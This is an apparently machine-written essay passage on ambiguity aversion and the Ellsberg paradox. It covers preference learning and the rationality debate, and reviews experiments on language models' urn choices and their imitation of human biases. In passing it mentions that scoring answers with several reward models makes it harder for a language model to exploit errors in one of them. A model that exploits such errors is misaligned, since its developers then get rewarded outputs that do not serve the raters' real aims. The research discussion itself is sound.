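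*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) adds a utility function, U, to inverse reinforcement learning for sequences of decisions. The person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), and the learner knows the reward function and has to find U. A curved U can make a choice depend on what the person has already earned. For example, someone who has earned nothing so far might take a safe €50, but if she already had €1,000, she might gamble on winning €150 or nothing. Most models in the field let choices depend only on the current situation, so they cannot describe this behaviour.

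Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 people from their lab full information about a small decision problem and asked what they would do. Ten described choices that depended on past rewards. This counts against the usual models, though it does not show that these people maximise expected utility. One environment was also not enough to identify the utility function U, because many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and two of them can imply different choices in other environments. Observing a person in every possible environment would identify U.

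This model averages over one distribution, so it cannot fit Ellsberg's choices either. It could still provide a separate measure of the person's attitude to known risks, which risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning lacks. A learner could hold that attitude fixed while inferring a set of distributions from tasks with unknown odds.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each action as random and try to learn its distribution. Their learner compares the demonstrations with its own policy using the full distribution of total rewards, not just the average. The policy then maximises a risk measure that the developer chooses, such as the average of the worst outcomes. The learner does not infer this measure.

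This risk measure depends only on how probable each total is. Two bets with the same prize and chance of winning therefore have the same value, and no single distribution over the colours can produce Ellsberg's choices. The learner could reproduce the choices by inferring that bets on the unknown urn have lower or more variable rewards. In one simulation, a risk-averse agent avoided a goal with an unpredictable reward, and the method correctly inferred that the reward was variable. The same inference would be wrong for someone making Ellsberg's choices, because both urns pay the same prizes. Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated tasks and recordings of mice, but not on human choices.

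### Raters who are unsure or mistaken

People who rate a language model's answers often cannot check whether an answer is right, so their comparisons depend on what they believe as well as on what they want. A learner can allow for this by averaging reward over the rater's beliefs b:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E_b[r(A)] − E_b[r(B)])))

Suppose a rater prefers a computer program because she thinks it has a 90% chance of working, when in fact it always fails. A learner that ignores her beliefs may conclude that she likes programs that fail, but one that is given her beliefs can infer that she wants programs that work.

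This corrects mistaken beliefs, but a single b still cannot represent an Ellsberg chooser. Suppose one answer gives advice that helps if a new drug works, and another gives advice that helps equally if it fails. The rater prefers an answer with a known 50% chance of the same benefit to either of them. To fit these choices, b would have to give both success and failure a probability below ½. A learner could fit a separate belief to each answer, but those beliefs would contradict each other, and the learner would treat her caution as a factual error.

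Replacing E_b with the lowest expected reward over a set of beliefs would represent the rater's caution directly. But developers would again need to know what she was unsure about, which a record of her preferred answers does not include. They could ask raters for a best guess and a range of probabilities, as Henkel did for weather events, and use the answers to help estimate the set.

### Caution about what the person wants

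Pessimistic learners use a minimum for a different reason, which is that the data leave several reward functions plausible. They judge each option by the lowest expected reward that any of these functions gives it. Developers training a language model can fit several reward models and score each answer by the lowest result, which makes it harder for the language model to exploit an error in one of them.

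The formula looks like maxmin expected utility, but the set contains the learner's guesses about what the person wants, not the person's priors about the world. Suppose an assistant is choosing an evening out for someone. It knows a film is worth 40 to her but thinks an opera could be worth either 0 or 100. A pessimistic assistant picks the film, even though she may know exactly how much she likes opera and be neutral towards ambiguity.

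Conversely, an assistant that is certain the maxmin bettor wants only money, with linear utility, has no uncertainty about her reward function to be pessimistic about. It could still choose the $100 bet on the unknown urn over the $80 bet on the known one, even though she prefers the $80 bet.

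## Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Choices between bets cannot show whether a person's caution is a mistake, so anyone who says it is needs another standard. Economists on both sides of the question mostly accept the same one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational, while Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that it need not be. Both accept a test that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains its consequences without giving her new facts. People who judge an event less likely than one of its parts usually fail this test, because they recognise the error once someone explains it.

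### Savage's axioms and Raiffa's coin

Savage meant his axioms as a standard of consistency, rather like the rules of logic. On this view, someone who finds that her choices violate the sure-thing principle should revise at least one of them, as she would if she found a contradiction in her beliefs. Savage himself first made the choices that Allais had predicted for lotteries with known odds, then changed one after seeing that they conflicted with his theory.

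The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave a more practical argument in 1961. The maxmin bettor prefers an $80 bet on the known urn to a $100 bet on either colour in the unknown urn. Raiffa's advice would be to take the unknown urn and toss a fair coin, betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If a share r of the balls are red, her chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½.

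The unknown mix no longer affects her chance of winning. That chance is the same with either urn, so taking the known urn lowers the prize she could win from $100 to $80 without making her more likely to win.

### A decision tree

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main charges concern choices made in stages. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, illustrates them with decision trees based on the three-colour urn. The same trees cause trouble for the bettor, who knows that a third of the balls are red and whose priors give black a probability of 0.233 to 0.433. One tree works like this:

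1. Someone draws a ball out of her sight. If it is yellow, she wins $100.
2. If it is not yellow, she learns this and bets on red or on black, again for $100.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which she values at $66.67. Planning to bet on red amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which she values at $56.67, so she plans to bet on black.

Suppose she then learns that the ball is not yellow, and updates each of her priors by Bayes' rule. The probability of black now ranges from 0.412 to 0.565, and that of red from 0.435 to 0.588. She values a bet on black at $41.18 and a bet on red at $43.48, so she abandons her plan and bets on red. Black was attractive because it hedged against yellow, and that hedge is now worthless.

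If she does not foresee this, she can lose money for certain. Suppose she can have "red or yellow" outright, or pay $1 to enter the tree. She expects to carry out her plan, so she thinks the tree is worth $66.67 and pays. If the ball is not yellow, she bets on red. Whatever colour the ball is, she ends up $1 worse off than if she had taken "red or yellow" outright.

If she does foresee it, she will prefer not to know whether the ball is yellow, because she would choose "black or yellow" without that information but in effect end up with "red or yellow" if she had it. She would therefore pay up to $10 to remain uninformed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should be embarrassed by this, just as a statistician should be embarrassed to refuse to look at free data.

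She could also force herself to keep to the plan, but then her later choice depends on money she has already spent. Suppose the $100 prize on yellow is an optional extra, for which she would pay up to $33.33. If she buys it and the ball is not yellow, she bets on black as planned. If she doesn't buy it, her best plan is to bet on red. Yet she chooses between red and black with the same information in both cases, and the only difference is a payment she cannot recover, which economics students learn to ignore.

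The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff worked out how someone could update her priors so that she always keeps to her plan. In this tree, the bettor would have to discard every prior that gave black a probability below about 0.256. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and that the bettor has learned nothing that counts against those priors in particular.

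### When the evidence does not support a single prior

Ellsberg defended these choices partly by pointing to the people who made them. He wrote that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in these situations. Savage was among those who kept to their choices after thinking them over. This is the right kind of evidence for a test based on regret, but it comes from an informal sample and does not explain why someone should resist the axioms.

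In *Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued that when the evidence does not favour one prior over another, it can be more rational to admit this than to pick one arbitrarily and act on it. The axioms require a person to act as if she had a prior but do not help her choose one. Someone who is sure, for no reason, that the unknown urn is 90% red can satisfy all of them. A rational person wants her choices to be both consistent and justified, and sometimes she cannot have both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein partly agreed, acknowledging in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

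Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, turned this idea into a formal model with two kinds of rational preference. A preference is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Given a set of priors C, the model ranks acts f and g as follows:

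- Objectively, f is at least as good as g if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in C.
- Subjectively, f is at least as good as g if its maxmin expected utility is at least as high.

The objective ranking can leave some pairs of acts unranked. But the person must choose in the end, so the subjective ranking covers every pair. For the bettor, whose priors value a $100 bet on red in the unknown urn at between $35 and $65, it works like this:

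| Sure amount offered instead of the bet | Do the priors agree? | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | Yes, the bet is better | The bet |
| $50 | No | $50 |
| $70 | Yes, $70 is better | $70 |

Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires her subjective ranking to follow the objective one wherever the objective one ranks two acts. Caution applies when she compares an ambiguous act with one whose value does not depend on the ambiguous states. If she cannot show that the ambiguous act is at least as good, her subjective ranking must place the other act at least as high. Together with axioms on each ranking separately, these two axioms lead to the maxmin model.

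The model also explains why someone might accept the independence axiom for one ranking and reject it for the other. If she can prove that f is at least as good as g, the proof still holds after she mixes both with a third act. But if she is indifferent between two bets only because she has no reason to prefer either, and mixing both with a third act turns one of them into a hedge, Gilboa and colleagues think she need not be embarrassed to prefer that one.

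Consistency is hard to dispute, but the aversion comes entirely from Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call a much more demanding assumption. Someone who settles on ½ as the probability of red and maximises expected utility also satisfies Consistency. The model therefore supports treating ambiguity aversion as one reasonable way to decide when the evidence leaves a choice open, but it does not imply that people who decide differently are making a mistake.

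In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. But he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for robust choices, and that these can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions because they depend on which other options are available.

### The order of the coin and the urn

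An ambiguity-averse person can accept Raiffa's arithmetic and still choose the urn with known proportions, because how much she values his coin toss depends on whether she thinks about the urn or the coin first.

| Considered first | Her reasoning | Value of the $100 coin bet |
|---|---|---|
| The urn | Whichever colour comes out, the coin matches it half the time | $50 |
| The coin | Heads gives her a bet on red worth $35, and tails a bet on black worth $35 | $35 |

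In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework the urn comes first, so their bettor would agree with Raiffa about the coin bet. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) argue that this fixed order is sometimes too restrictive to account fully for ambiguity aversion. But in experiments the order seems to make little difference. Baillon and colleagues found this with their die, and other experimenters have found it with coins.

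Even someone who thinks about the urn first may be unable to commit to the result of the toss, as Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) point out in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*. Once the coin has landed heads, she has an ordinary bet on red, worth $35 to her, and would rather switch to the known urn or toss again. The coin therefore helps her only if someone else makes the result binding.

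If someone does offer an ambiguity-averse person a binding coin bet, most models of ambiguity aversion imply that she will not choose a worse bet on the known urn. The coin bet is better whichever colour comes out, and in these models people never choose an option that is worse in every state. Raiffa's argument therefore counts against people who turn down a binding coin bet, but not against people who are never offered one.

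### Can ambiguity-averse people plan consistently?

The objections about decision trees are harder to answer, because the sure-thing principle makes planning easy. Siniscalchi explains that the principle, combined with Savage's rule for updating preferences, is equivalent to requiring that a choice depend only on what can still happen and that a person carry out the plan she thought best at the start. A theory that allows every kind of ambiguity aversion has to give up at least one of these requirements.

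Epstein and Schneider proposed a condition in 2003 that keeps both by restricting the set of priors. They call it rectangularity. Take any two priors P and Q in C, and any event E that the person might learn has happened. If she uses P for the probability of E and Q for the probabilities of states within E, the resulting prior

R(s) = P(E) × Q(s | E)

must also be in C. A person who satisfies this condition and updates every prior by Bayes' rule will never want to abandon her plan.

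The bettor satisfies the condition if she will learn only whether the ball is red, because all her priors give red a probability of ⅓. She violates it if she will learn whether the ball is yellow. One of her priors gives "not yellow" a probability of 0.767, and another gives red a probability of 0.588 if the ball is not yellow. Multiplying these probabilities gives red a probability of 0.45, but she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

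Adding the missing priors would make her plans consistent, but she would no longer make the second of Ellsberg's choices. The added priors allow red to be more likely than ⅓, so she would now value "black or yellow" at only $54.90. She would still value "red or yellow" at $56.67, so she would plan to bet on red and would do so. Rectangularity therefore lets ambiguity-averse people plan consistently for some kinds of information, but in this tree it removes the behaviour it was supposed to accommodate. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not leave out the awkward cases.

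Siniscalchi instead drops the requirement that people carry out the plan they first thought best. In his account, a person predicts what she will choose later, then picks the best plan that she will follow. The bettor knows she will switch to red, so she values the tree at $56.67 and does not pay $1 to enter it. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also describes a way of making Ellsberg's choices that its author says nobody can exploit through a series of trades.

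She would still pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow, but Siniscalchi denies that this means she dislikes information. Learning the answer gives her information but also takes away her ability to commit to black. If she could commit in advance, information could not hurt her, because she could commit to ignoring it.

He illustrates this with a modified tree, in which the bettor must choose between a bet that pays on red or yellow and a bet that pays only on black. If she learns nothing, she chooses the first, worth $56.67. If she learns whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, she plans to take the red-or-yellow bet if it is and the black bet if it isn't. This plan pays on black or yellow and is worth $66.67, so the information is worth $10 to her. If she cannot commit, she will choose the first bet whatever she learns, so her inability to commit cancels the entire benefit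 of the information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes has an urge he can't reason away, whereas a person can change how she thinks about uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that the test already gives her time to reconsider. If she keeps her preferences after thinking about their consequences, he thinks the objection expresses the critics' own taste for consistency.

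Both sides agree that it is irrational to pay $1 to end up with a worse version of an available bet. Whether it is also irrational to pay to avoid information depends on whether people still want to do so after they understand the decision tree. Theory alone cannot settle this question about their considered preferences.

### Avoiding unknown odds that can only help

If people avoid ambiguity because the odds might be bad, they should have no reason to avoid it when unknown odds can only help. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested this with 708 Americans. In the main bet, someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again. The participant wins $3 if the colours match. If a share p of the balls are red, the chance of a match is

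p² + (1 − p)².

If the first ball is put back before the second is drawn, the chance that the two match in color is 50% for an evenly mixed urn and higher for any other mix, such as 52% for 60 red and 40 blue balls. A bet on a match is therefore at least as good with the unknown urn as with an evenly mixed one, however the experimenters filled it.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average certainty equivalent |
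|---|---|---|
| One ball, half-red urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two balls, half-red urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two balls, unknown urn | 50% or more | $1.01 |

About 55% of participants valued the one-ball bet on the half-red urn above the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. About 45% still preferred the half-red urn when both bets used two balls. The maxmin and smooth models cannot explain either preference in a straightforward way, because the bet on the unknown urn never has a lower chance of winning.

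Jabarian and Lazarus considered whether people had misunderstood the bet. They gave 179 participants two-ball bets on urns with partly known contents. On average, these participants valued the bet at $0.99 if the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, at $1.32 for 60 to 100, and at $2.08 for 95 to 100, so most seemed to realise that a lopsided urn is better. But people who considered these bets first were not significantly less likely to avoid the unknown urn later. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, even when it cannot hurt them.

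The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Someone can see that an urn with at least 95 red balls is good without realising that an even mix is the worst case. The bet on 40 to 60 red balls wins between 50% and 52% of the time, so its chance of winning is barely ambiguous. Yet people valued it 11 cents below the average value of the two-ball bet on the half-red urn, which suggests that many did not work out the odds.

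Some people may also have thought that the unknown mix changed between draws. If the maxmin bettor believed this, her worst case would be a 35% chance of red on one draw and 65% on the other. The chance of a match would be only 45.5%, so she would have a reason to prefer the half-red urn. Participants valued a bet on draws from two separately filled urns about the same as a bet on two draws from one unknown urn, so Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out this belief. But they found no sign that people expected anyone to change the mix in response to the first ball.

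### Complexity and suspicion

Half of the 17-cent gap between the first and last bets in the two-ball experiment arises even when the odds are known. People valued the two-ball bet on the half-red urn 8.5 cents below the one-ball bet, although both win half the time. In the 2022 version of the paper, Jabarian and Lazarus measured how closely this aversion correlates with ambiguity aversion. They calculated how much less each participant valued each of several bets than the one-ball bet, then correlated these discounts after correcting for measurement error.

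| Discount compared with the two-ball bet on the unknown urn | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One ball, unknown urn (Ellsberg's bet) | 0.89 |
| Two balls, half-red urn | 0.95 |
| One ball, urn with every mix equally likely | 0.95 |

People who marked down the ambiguous bet also tended to mark down the last two bets, which have known odds and are merely complicated. This fits Halevy's finding about compound lotteries. But the correlations probably overstate the link, because every discount is measured from the same one-ball bet. Someone who particularly likes that bet, for whatever reason, will have large discounts on all the others.

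Other people may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that someone else knows what is in it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this explains Ellsberg's choices. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet or a deal often know more about it than those who accept, as when someone sells a used car. Caution makes sense in such cases, and people may carry the habit into experiments where nobody is trying to take advantage of them.

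Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* tested this explanation. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, the participants don't know the odds but someone else does. When Chen removed this asymmetry but kept the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. This strongly supports suspicion as a cause.

Suspicion would still be a mistake in many experiments. If a person can choose her own colour after someone has filled the urn, nobody can rig it against her without predicting her choice. Yet half of Baillon and colleagues' control group chose the bag with known odds after picking their own colour. Either people apply the habit of suspicion where it doesn't help them, or they have another reason to avoid unknown odds.

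### Do people change their minds?

The most direct way to apply the test of regret is to explain the argument to people and see what they then choose. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments, based on the independence axiom, for and against the choices of Allais and Ellsberg. Violations of the axiom remained common after people had read a clear case for it.

Kuzmics and colleagues used Raiffa's coin instead. Students in California could win $10 by betting on a white ball from a box with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from a box with an unknown mix of the two. Some could also commit to betting on green or yellow according to a coin flip, which wins 50% of the time, compared with 49% for white.

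Before choosing, some students watched two short videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball comes out. The other explained that once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning. Students who were not offered the coin bet watched versions about an imaginary coin. Each student made only one choice, so nobody had a reason to hedge across questions.

| | No videos | Both videos |
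|---|---|---|
| Coin bet available: chose white | 37% | 23% |
| Coin bet available: chose the coin | 26% | 55% |
| No coin bet: chose white | 45% | 58% |

When the coin bet was available, the videos led more students to take it and fewer to choose white, though the fall in bets on white was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Without a coin bet, the share choosing white rose, but this could be chance. Among students who had seen both videos, far more chose white when there was no coin bet (p < 0.001). Kuzmics and colleagues had not planned this last comparison.

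These changes bring choices closer to models of ambiguity aversion, which rule out a bet on white when a binding coin bet is available and allow it otherwise. If the videos had taught students to maximise expected utility, white should have become less popular in both cases. However, different students chose with and without the videos, so the figures do not show how many changed their minds. Among students without the coin bet, 17% said the videos made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those with it.

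Kuzmics and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck that did follow individuals, though with known odds. People said which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed this out. In 47% of these cases people changed their choices to fit the axiom, and in 13% they gave it up. So when the odds are known, people often see their own departures from expected utility as errors. Discussion may also lead people to revise ambiguity-averse choices, since several studies have found that people choose more neutrally in groups or when others are watching.

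### Which parts look like errors?

The clearest error is rejecting a binding coin bet in favor of a bet with a smaller chance of the same prize. The main models of ambiguity aversion do not allow this, and fewer people did it after hearing the argument. Valuing a bet with known odds less because it has two stages also looks like an arithmetic mistake, so some of what experiments measure as ambiguity aversion is probably error.

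The two-ball result is harder to classify. If people avoid the unknown urn because they miscalculate the odds, they are making a mistake, and a better explanation should change their choice. If they reason correctly but dislike unknown odds, they are giving up some chance of winning money for peace of mind, which may be worth it to them. The experiment does not distinguish between these two groups. Suspicion of a bet is reasonable when someone better informed sets its terms, but it is a mistake when the person betting can protect herself by choosing the colour.

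None of these findings shows that preferring the known urn is a mistake when there is no binding coin bet. The decision-tree arguments show that this preference can have drawbacks in later choices, but a person who plans ahead can avoid certain losses and may accept the remaining drawbacks. Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that at least 23% of students who saw both videos behave in ways that no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows. They estimate that at most 35% fit those models but not expected utility, and that the rest fit expected utility.

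## Do language models show ambiguity aversion of their own?

When an AI chooses for someone, its own tendencies affect the choice. In the few experiments that have given language models Ellsberg's choice between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, most models chose the known odds nearly every time, more consistently than people do. But both urns paid the same prize, so these experiments do not show that a model would give anything up to avoid ambiguity.

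### Ellsberg's question

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve language models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. One question used Ellsberg's original two urns. Each model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red and then, in the same prompt, for a $20 bet on black.

They asked each model each question 100 times. The table shows how often the leading large model from each of four companies gave the typical human answer to this question and to five others about preferences.

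| Typical human answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the known urn for both colours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Take a sure gain, but gamble to avoid a sure loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but not on a $125 item | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
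| Turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Prefer a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but a sure $5 loss to a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only on Ellsberg's question did all four models give the typical human answer every time.

A language model that only moderately favours one answer can still give it a hundred times in a row. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. Bini and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0.5. This squares the odds between two words, so three-to-one odds in favour of the known urn become nine to one. They also used a cutoff that keeps only the most likely words needed to reach 90% of the probability, which could then remove the other answer altogether.

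They also added a sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points, while asking the model to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about four. Both figures are averages over all twelve models and all six preference questions, so they don't show the effect on the Ellsberg question alone.

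### Aversion or a tie-break?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered a similar choice to smaller models that anyone can download: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unstated mix. They varied the prize and shuffled the order of the options. Most models took the known urn almost every time. Only about half of the people in Baillon and colleagues' control group did, though they had to accept a slightly smaller prize to do so.

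The version of Olmo3-7B that answers without reasoning chose mostly by the order of the options, so although its answers seemed neutral, we can't infer anything about its attitude to ambiguity from them.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret for the others too. Tak and colleagues had the models always produce their most likely next word, so even a slight preference could look like a complete one. In their sample question only red wins, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls would choose the known urn even if it were not averse to ambiguity. Bini and colleagues' version asks about both colours, which rules out that explanation.

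The reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, came close to maximising expected value. Qwen3-4B, for example, took a gamble when its average payoff was higher than the sure alternative and refused when it was lower. It took stated probabilities almost at face value and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains. Tak and colleagues list the model's near-complete ambiguity aversion as an exception.

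It need not be an exception, because if the model thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, both bets have the same expected value and it can always take the known urn without breaking its rule. The same is true of the four models that took the known urn for both colours. Ellsberg's contradiction arises only if the chooser strictly prefers the known urn, and a forced choice between equal prizes doesn't show whether the chooser has that preference or just breaks ties in favour of the known urn.

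Experiments on people avoid this problem by asking subjects to price each bet, as Halevy did, or by making the prizes unequal, as Baillon and colleagues did. Either method would work for a language model. Suppose the known urn pays $30 and the experimenter gradually raises the prize on the unknown one. A model that only breaks ties in favour of known odds should switch to the unknown urn by $31, whereas the maxmin bettor with priors from 0.35 to 0.65 would not switch until about $43.

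The model's preference for known odds also changes with its simulated mood, so a single measurement cannot capture it. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn slightly more often. When they added a pattern associated with sadness to its activations, it chose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Sadness appears to reduce ambiguity aversion in people as well.

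### How closely models follow expected utility

A different kind of experiment measures how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, ran one on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 30 urn gambles with prizes from $0 to $3. According to *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, a report on the GPT-4o part of the work, eight of the gambles gave the number of balls of every colour. The others left the mix partly unknown.

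The language model first wrote a short assessment of each gamble. It then used these assessments to choose from menus of two to four gambles, making about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner fitted a version of the Boltzmann model to these choices, estimating beliefs, utilities and the consistency parameter β.

For GPT-4o, the estimate of β fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. If two gambles differ by 0.02 in expected utility on Helzner's scale, GPT-4o would pick the better one about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 74% at 1.5. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates moved up and down between 53 and 85, and the data were too noisy to show whether temperature mattered.

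Helzner warns that this is not a test of ambiguity aversion, even though the gambles resemble Ellsberg's. Aversion could appear in the fitted model as pessimistic beliefs or noise, as it can when a preference learner is fitted to the maxmin bettor's choices. GPT-4o's high β therefore does not show that it is neutral towards unknown odds. To test for aversion, Helzner suggests estimating β separately for each level of ambiguity, or comparing the model's fit with that of an alternative such as alpha-maxmin.

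### Why might a model favour known odds?

Language models might show ambiguity aversion because they imitate people. Their training text presumably includes many accounts of Ellsberg's paradox, which usually report that most people prefer the urn with known proportions. Models may copy this preference even though the accounts often call it irrational. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copied human behaviour even from papers that described it as a bias.

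The experiment tested language models for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Each model read the abstract of a scientific paper and then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets. The table shows how heavily the models weighed losses relative to gains. A value of 1 means they weighed both equally.

| Abstract the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
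| Reports strong loss aversion in people | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Reports almost none | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without an abstract, the figure for GPT-4o was 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to use only the information in the abstract, which may explain some of the increase to 1.79. But they gave no such instruction in an earlier experiment, and the models still copied the results of an invented study, about equally whether it had 43 participants or 10,583.

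Bini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave models a summary of well-known human biases with an instruction to avoid them. On three questions about risk, the models answered rationally 29 percentage points less often than when they were only asked to be rational.

All this evidence concerns the effect of text in the prompt, which may not influence models in the same way as training text, and none of it concerns ambiguity. If imitation explains the urn choices, they may be fairly easy to change. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, the models learned that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies. The models followed this preference in 37.5% of runs when doing so didn't reduce the expected payoff, but in only 17% when it halved the expected payoff.

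A model could also pick up human habits from everyday language rather than from research. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests this explanation for human-like choices by models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

A second possibility is that training makes models cautious. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models answered preference questions more like people, and they conjecture that training on human feedback is partly responsible. This is plausible, because raters who dislike unknown odds would rate answers that avoid them higher. But all twelve models had received such training, so the differences between them would have to come from how much they received or how well it worked.

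There is some evidence that language models are cautious about risk in general. In the simulated auctions of *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models acting as sellers set the lowest price they would accept. Without instructions about risk, they set prices close to those they chose when told to be risk-averse. But GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral. These models still favoured the urn with known odds, so if caution explains this preference, it must be specific to unknown odds.

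Models may also recognise the puzzle and apply a ready-made rule, such as taking the known odds when all else is equal. They give uniform answers to other famous puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor forecasts whether a person will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly, and then the person chooses. The LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, all took one box.

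A ready-made rule would explain why models answer Ellsberg's question so uniformly, and why models that calculate expected values elsewhere still favour the known urn. But models could also give such uniform answers by imitating people. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using the standard urns, because models would choose the known urn in either case.

Asking a model for its probabilities may not show whether it is ambiguity averse either. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment task given to eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Irrelevant cues changed the models' recommendations even though their stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones. A model could therefore give equal probabilities for red and black in the unknown urn and still avoid betting on a draw from that urn.

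### Newer models and less familiar tasks

No published study seems to have tested current frontier models for ambiguity aversion. The closest experiments on recent models concern risk.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied 20 frontier and open models and a matched group of people, sometimes stating the odds of each option and sometimes showing only a history of past outcomes. The models fell into two groups, which the paper calls reasoning and conversational. A history of outcomes leaves the true odds partly unknown, as Ellsberg's four sample draws did, so this design resembles everyday ambiguity more than the textbook urn does. But measuring ambiguity aversion would require offering a choice between a bet with stated odds and a bet known only from its history, with evidence that both win equally often.

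Another experiment suggests that the answer could depend on whether a model is asked to choose between options or to price them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, also on LessWrong, covers Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In one example, a small business has two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommended calling the first lead, but in a separate session it put a higher price on the second. All the odds were known, but choices and prices could also favor different options when the odds are unknown. A model that always chooses the urn with known odds might put the same price on both urns, or even a higher price on the one with unknown odds.

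### What the urn results leave open about agents

An agent that spends real money rarely chooses between two bets with equal prizes. It may have to decide, for example, whether a supplier's lower price makes up for its lack of a track record. The urn experiments did not measure this kind of trade-off. They also labelled the odds as known or unknown, whereas an agent usually has to judge for itself how good the evidence is, and may be able to look for more or ask its client.

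Nothing was at stake for the models either. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to state a preference between $20 and $30. Before picking $30, it repeatedly considered answering that it was indifferent because an AI cannot receive money.

Medical and legal choices resemble these tests even less. A model assisting a doctor might favour a treatment with well-documented odds because it is averse to ambiguity, because it is following clinical guidelines, or because the evidence for the alternative is worse. The urn results cannot show which reason applies. Helzner's other task, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which insurance claims to investigate, is closer to professional work, but it also measured consistency with expected utility rather than attitudes to ambiguity.

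Bini and colleagues asked the models which bet they themselves preferred, which may differ from what they would choose for a client. For example, the experiments don't show which bet any of these models would pick for a client choosing between an $80 bet on the known urn and a $100 bet on the unknown one, or whether the model would first ask how she feels about unknown odds.

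## Should an AI acting for a person reproduce their ambiguity aversion?

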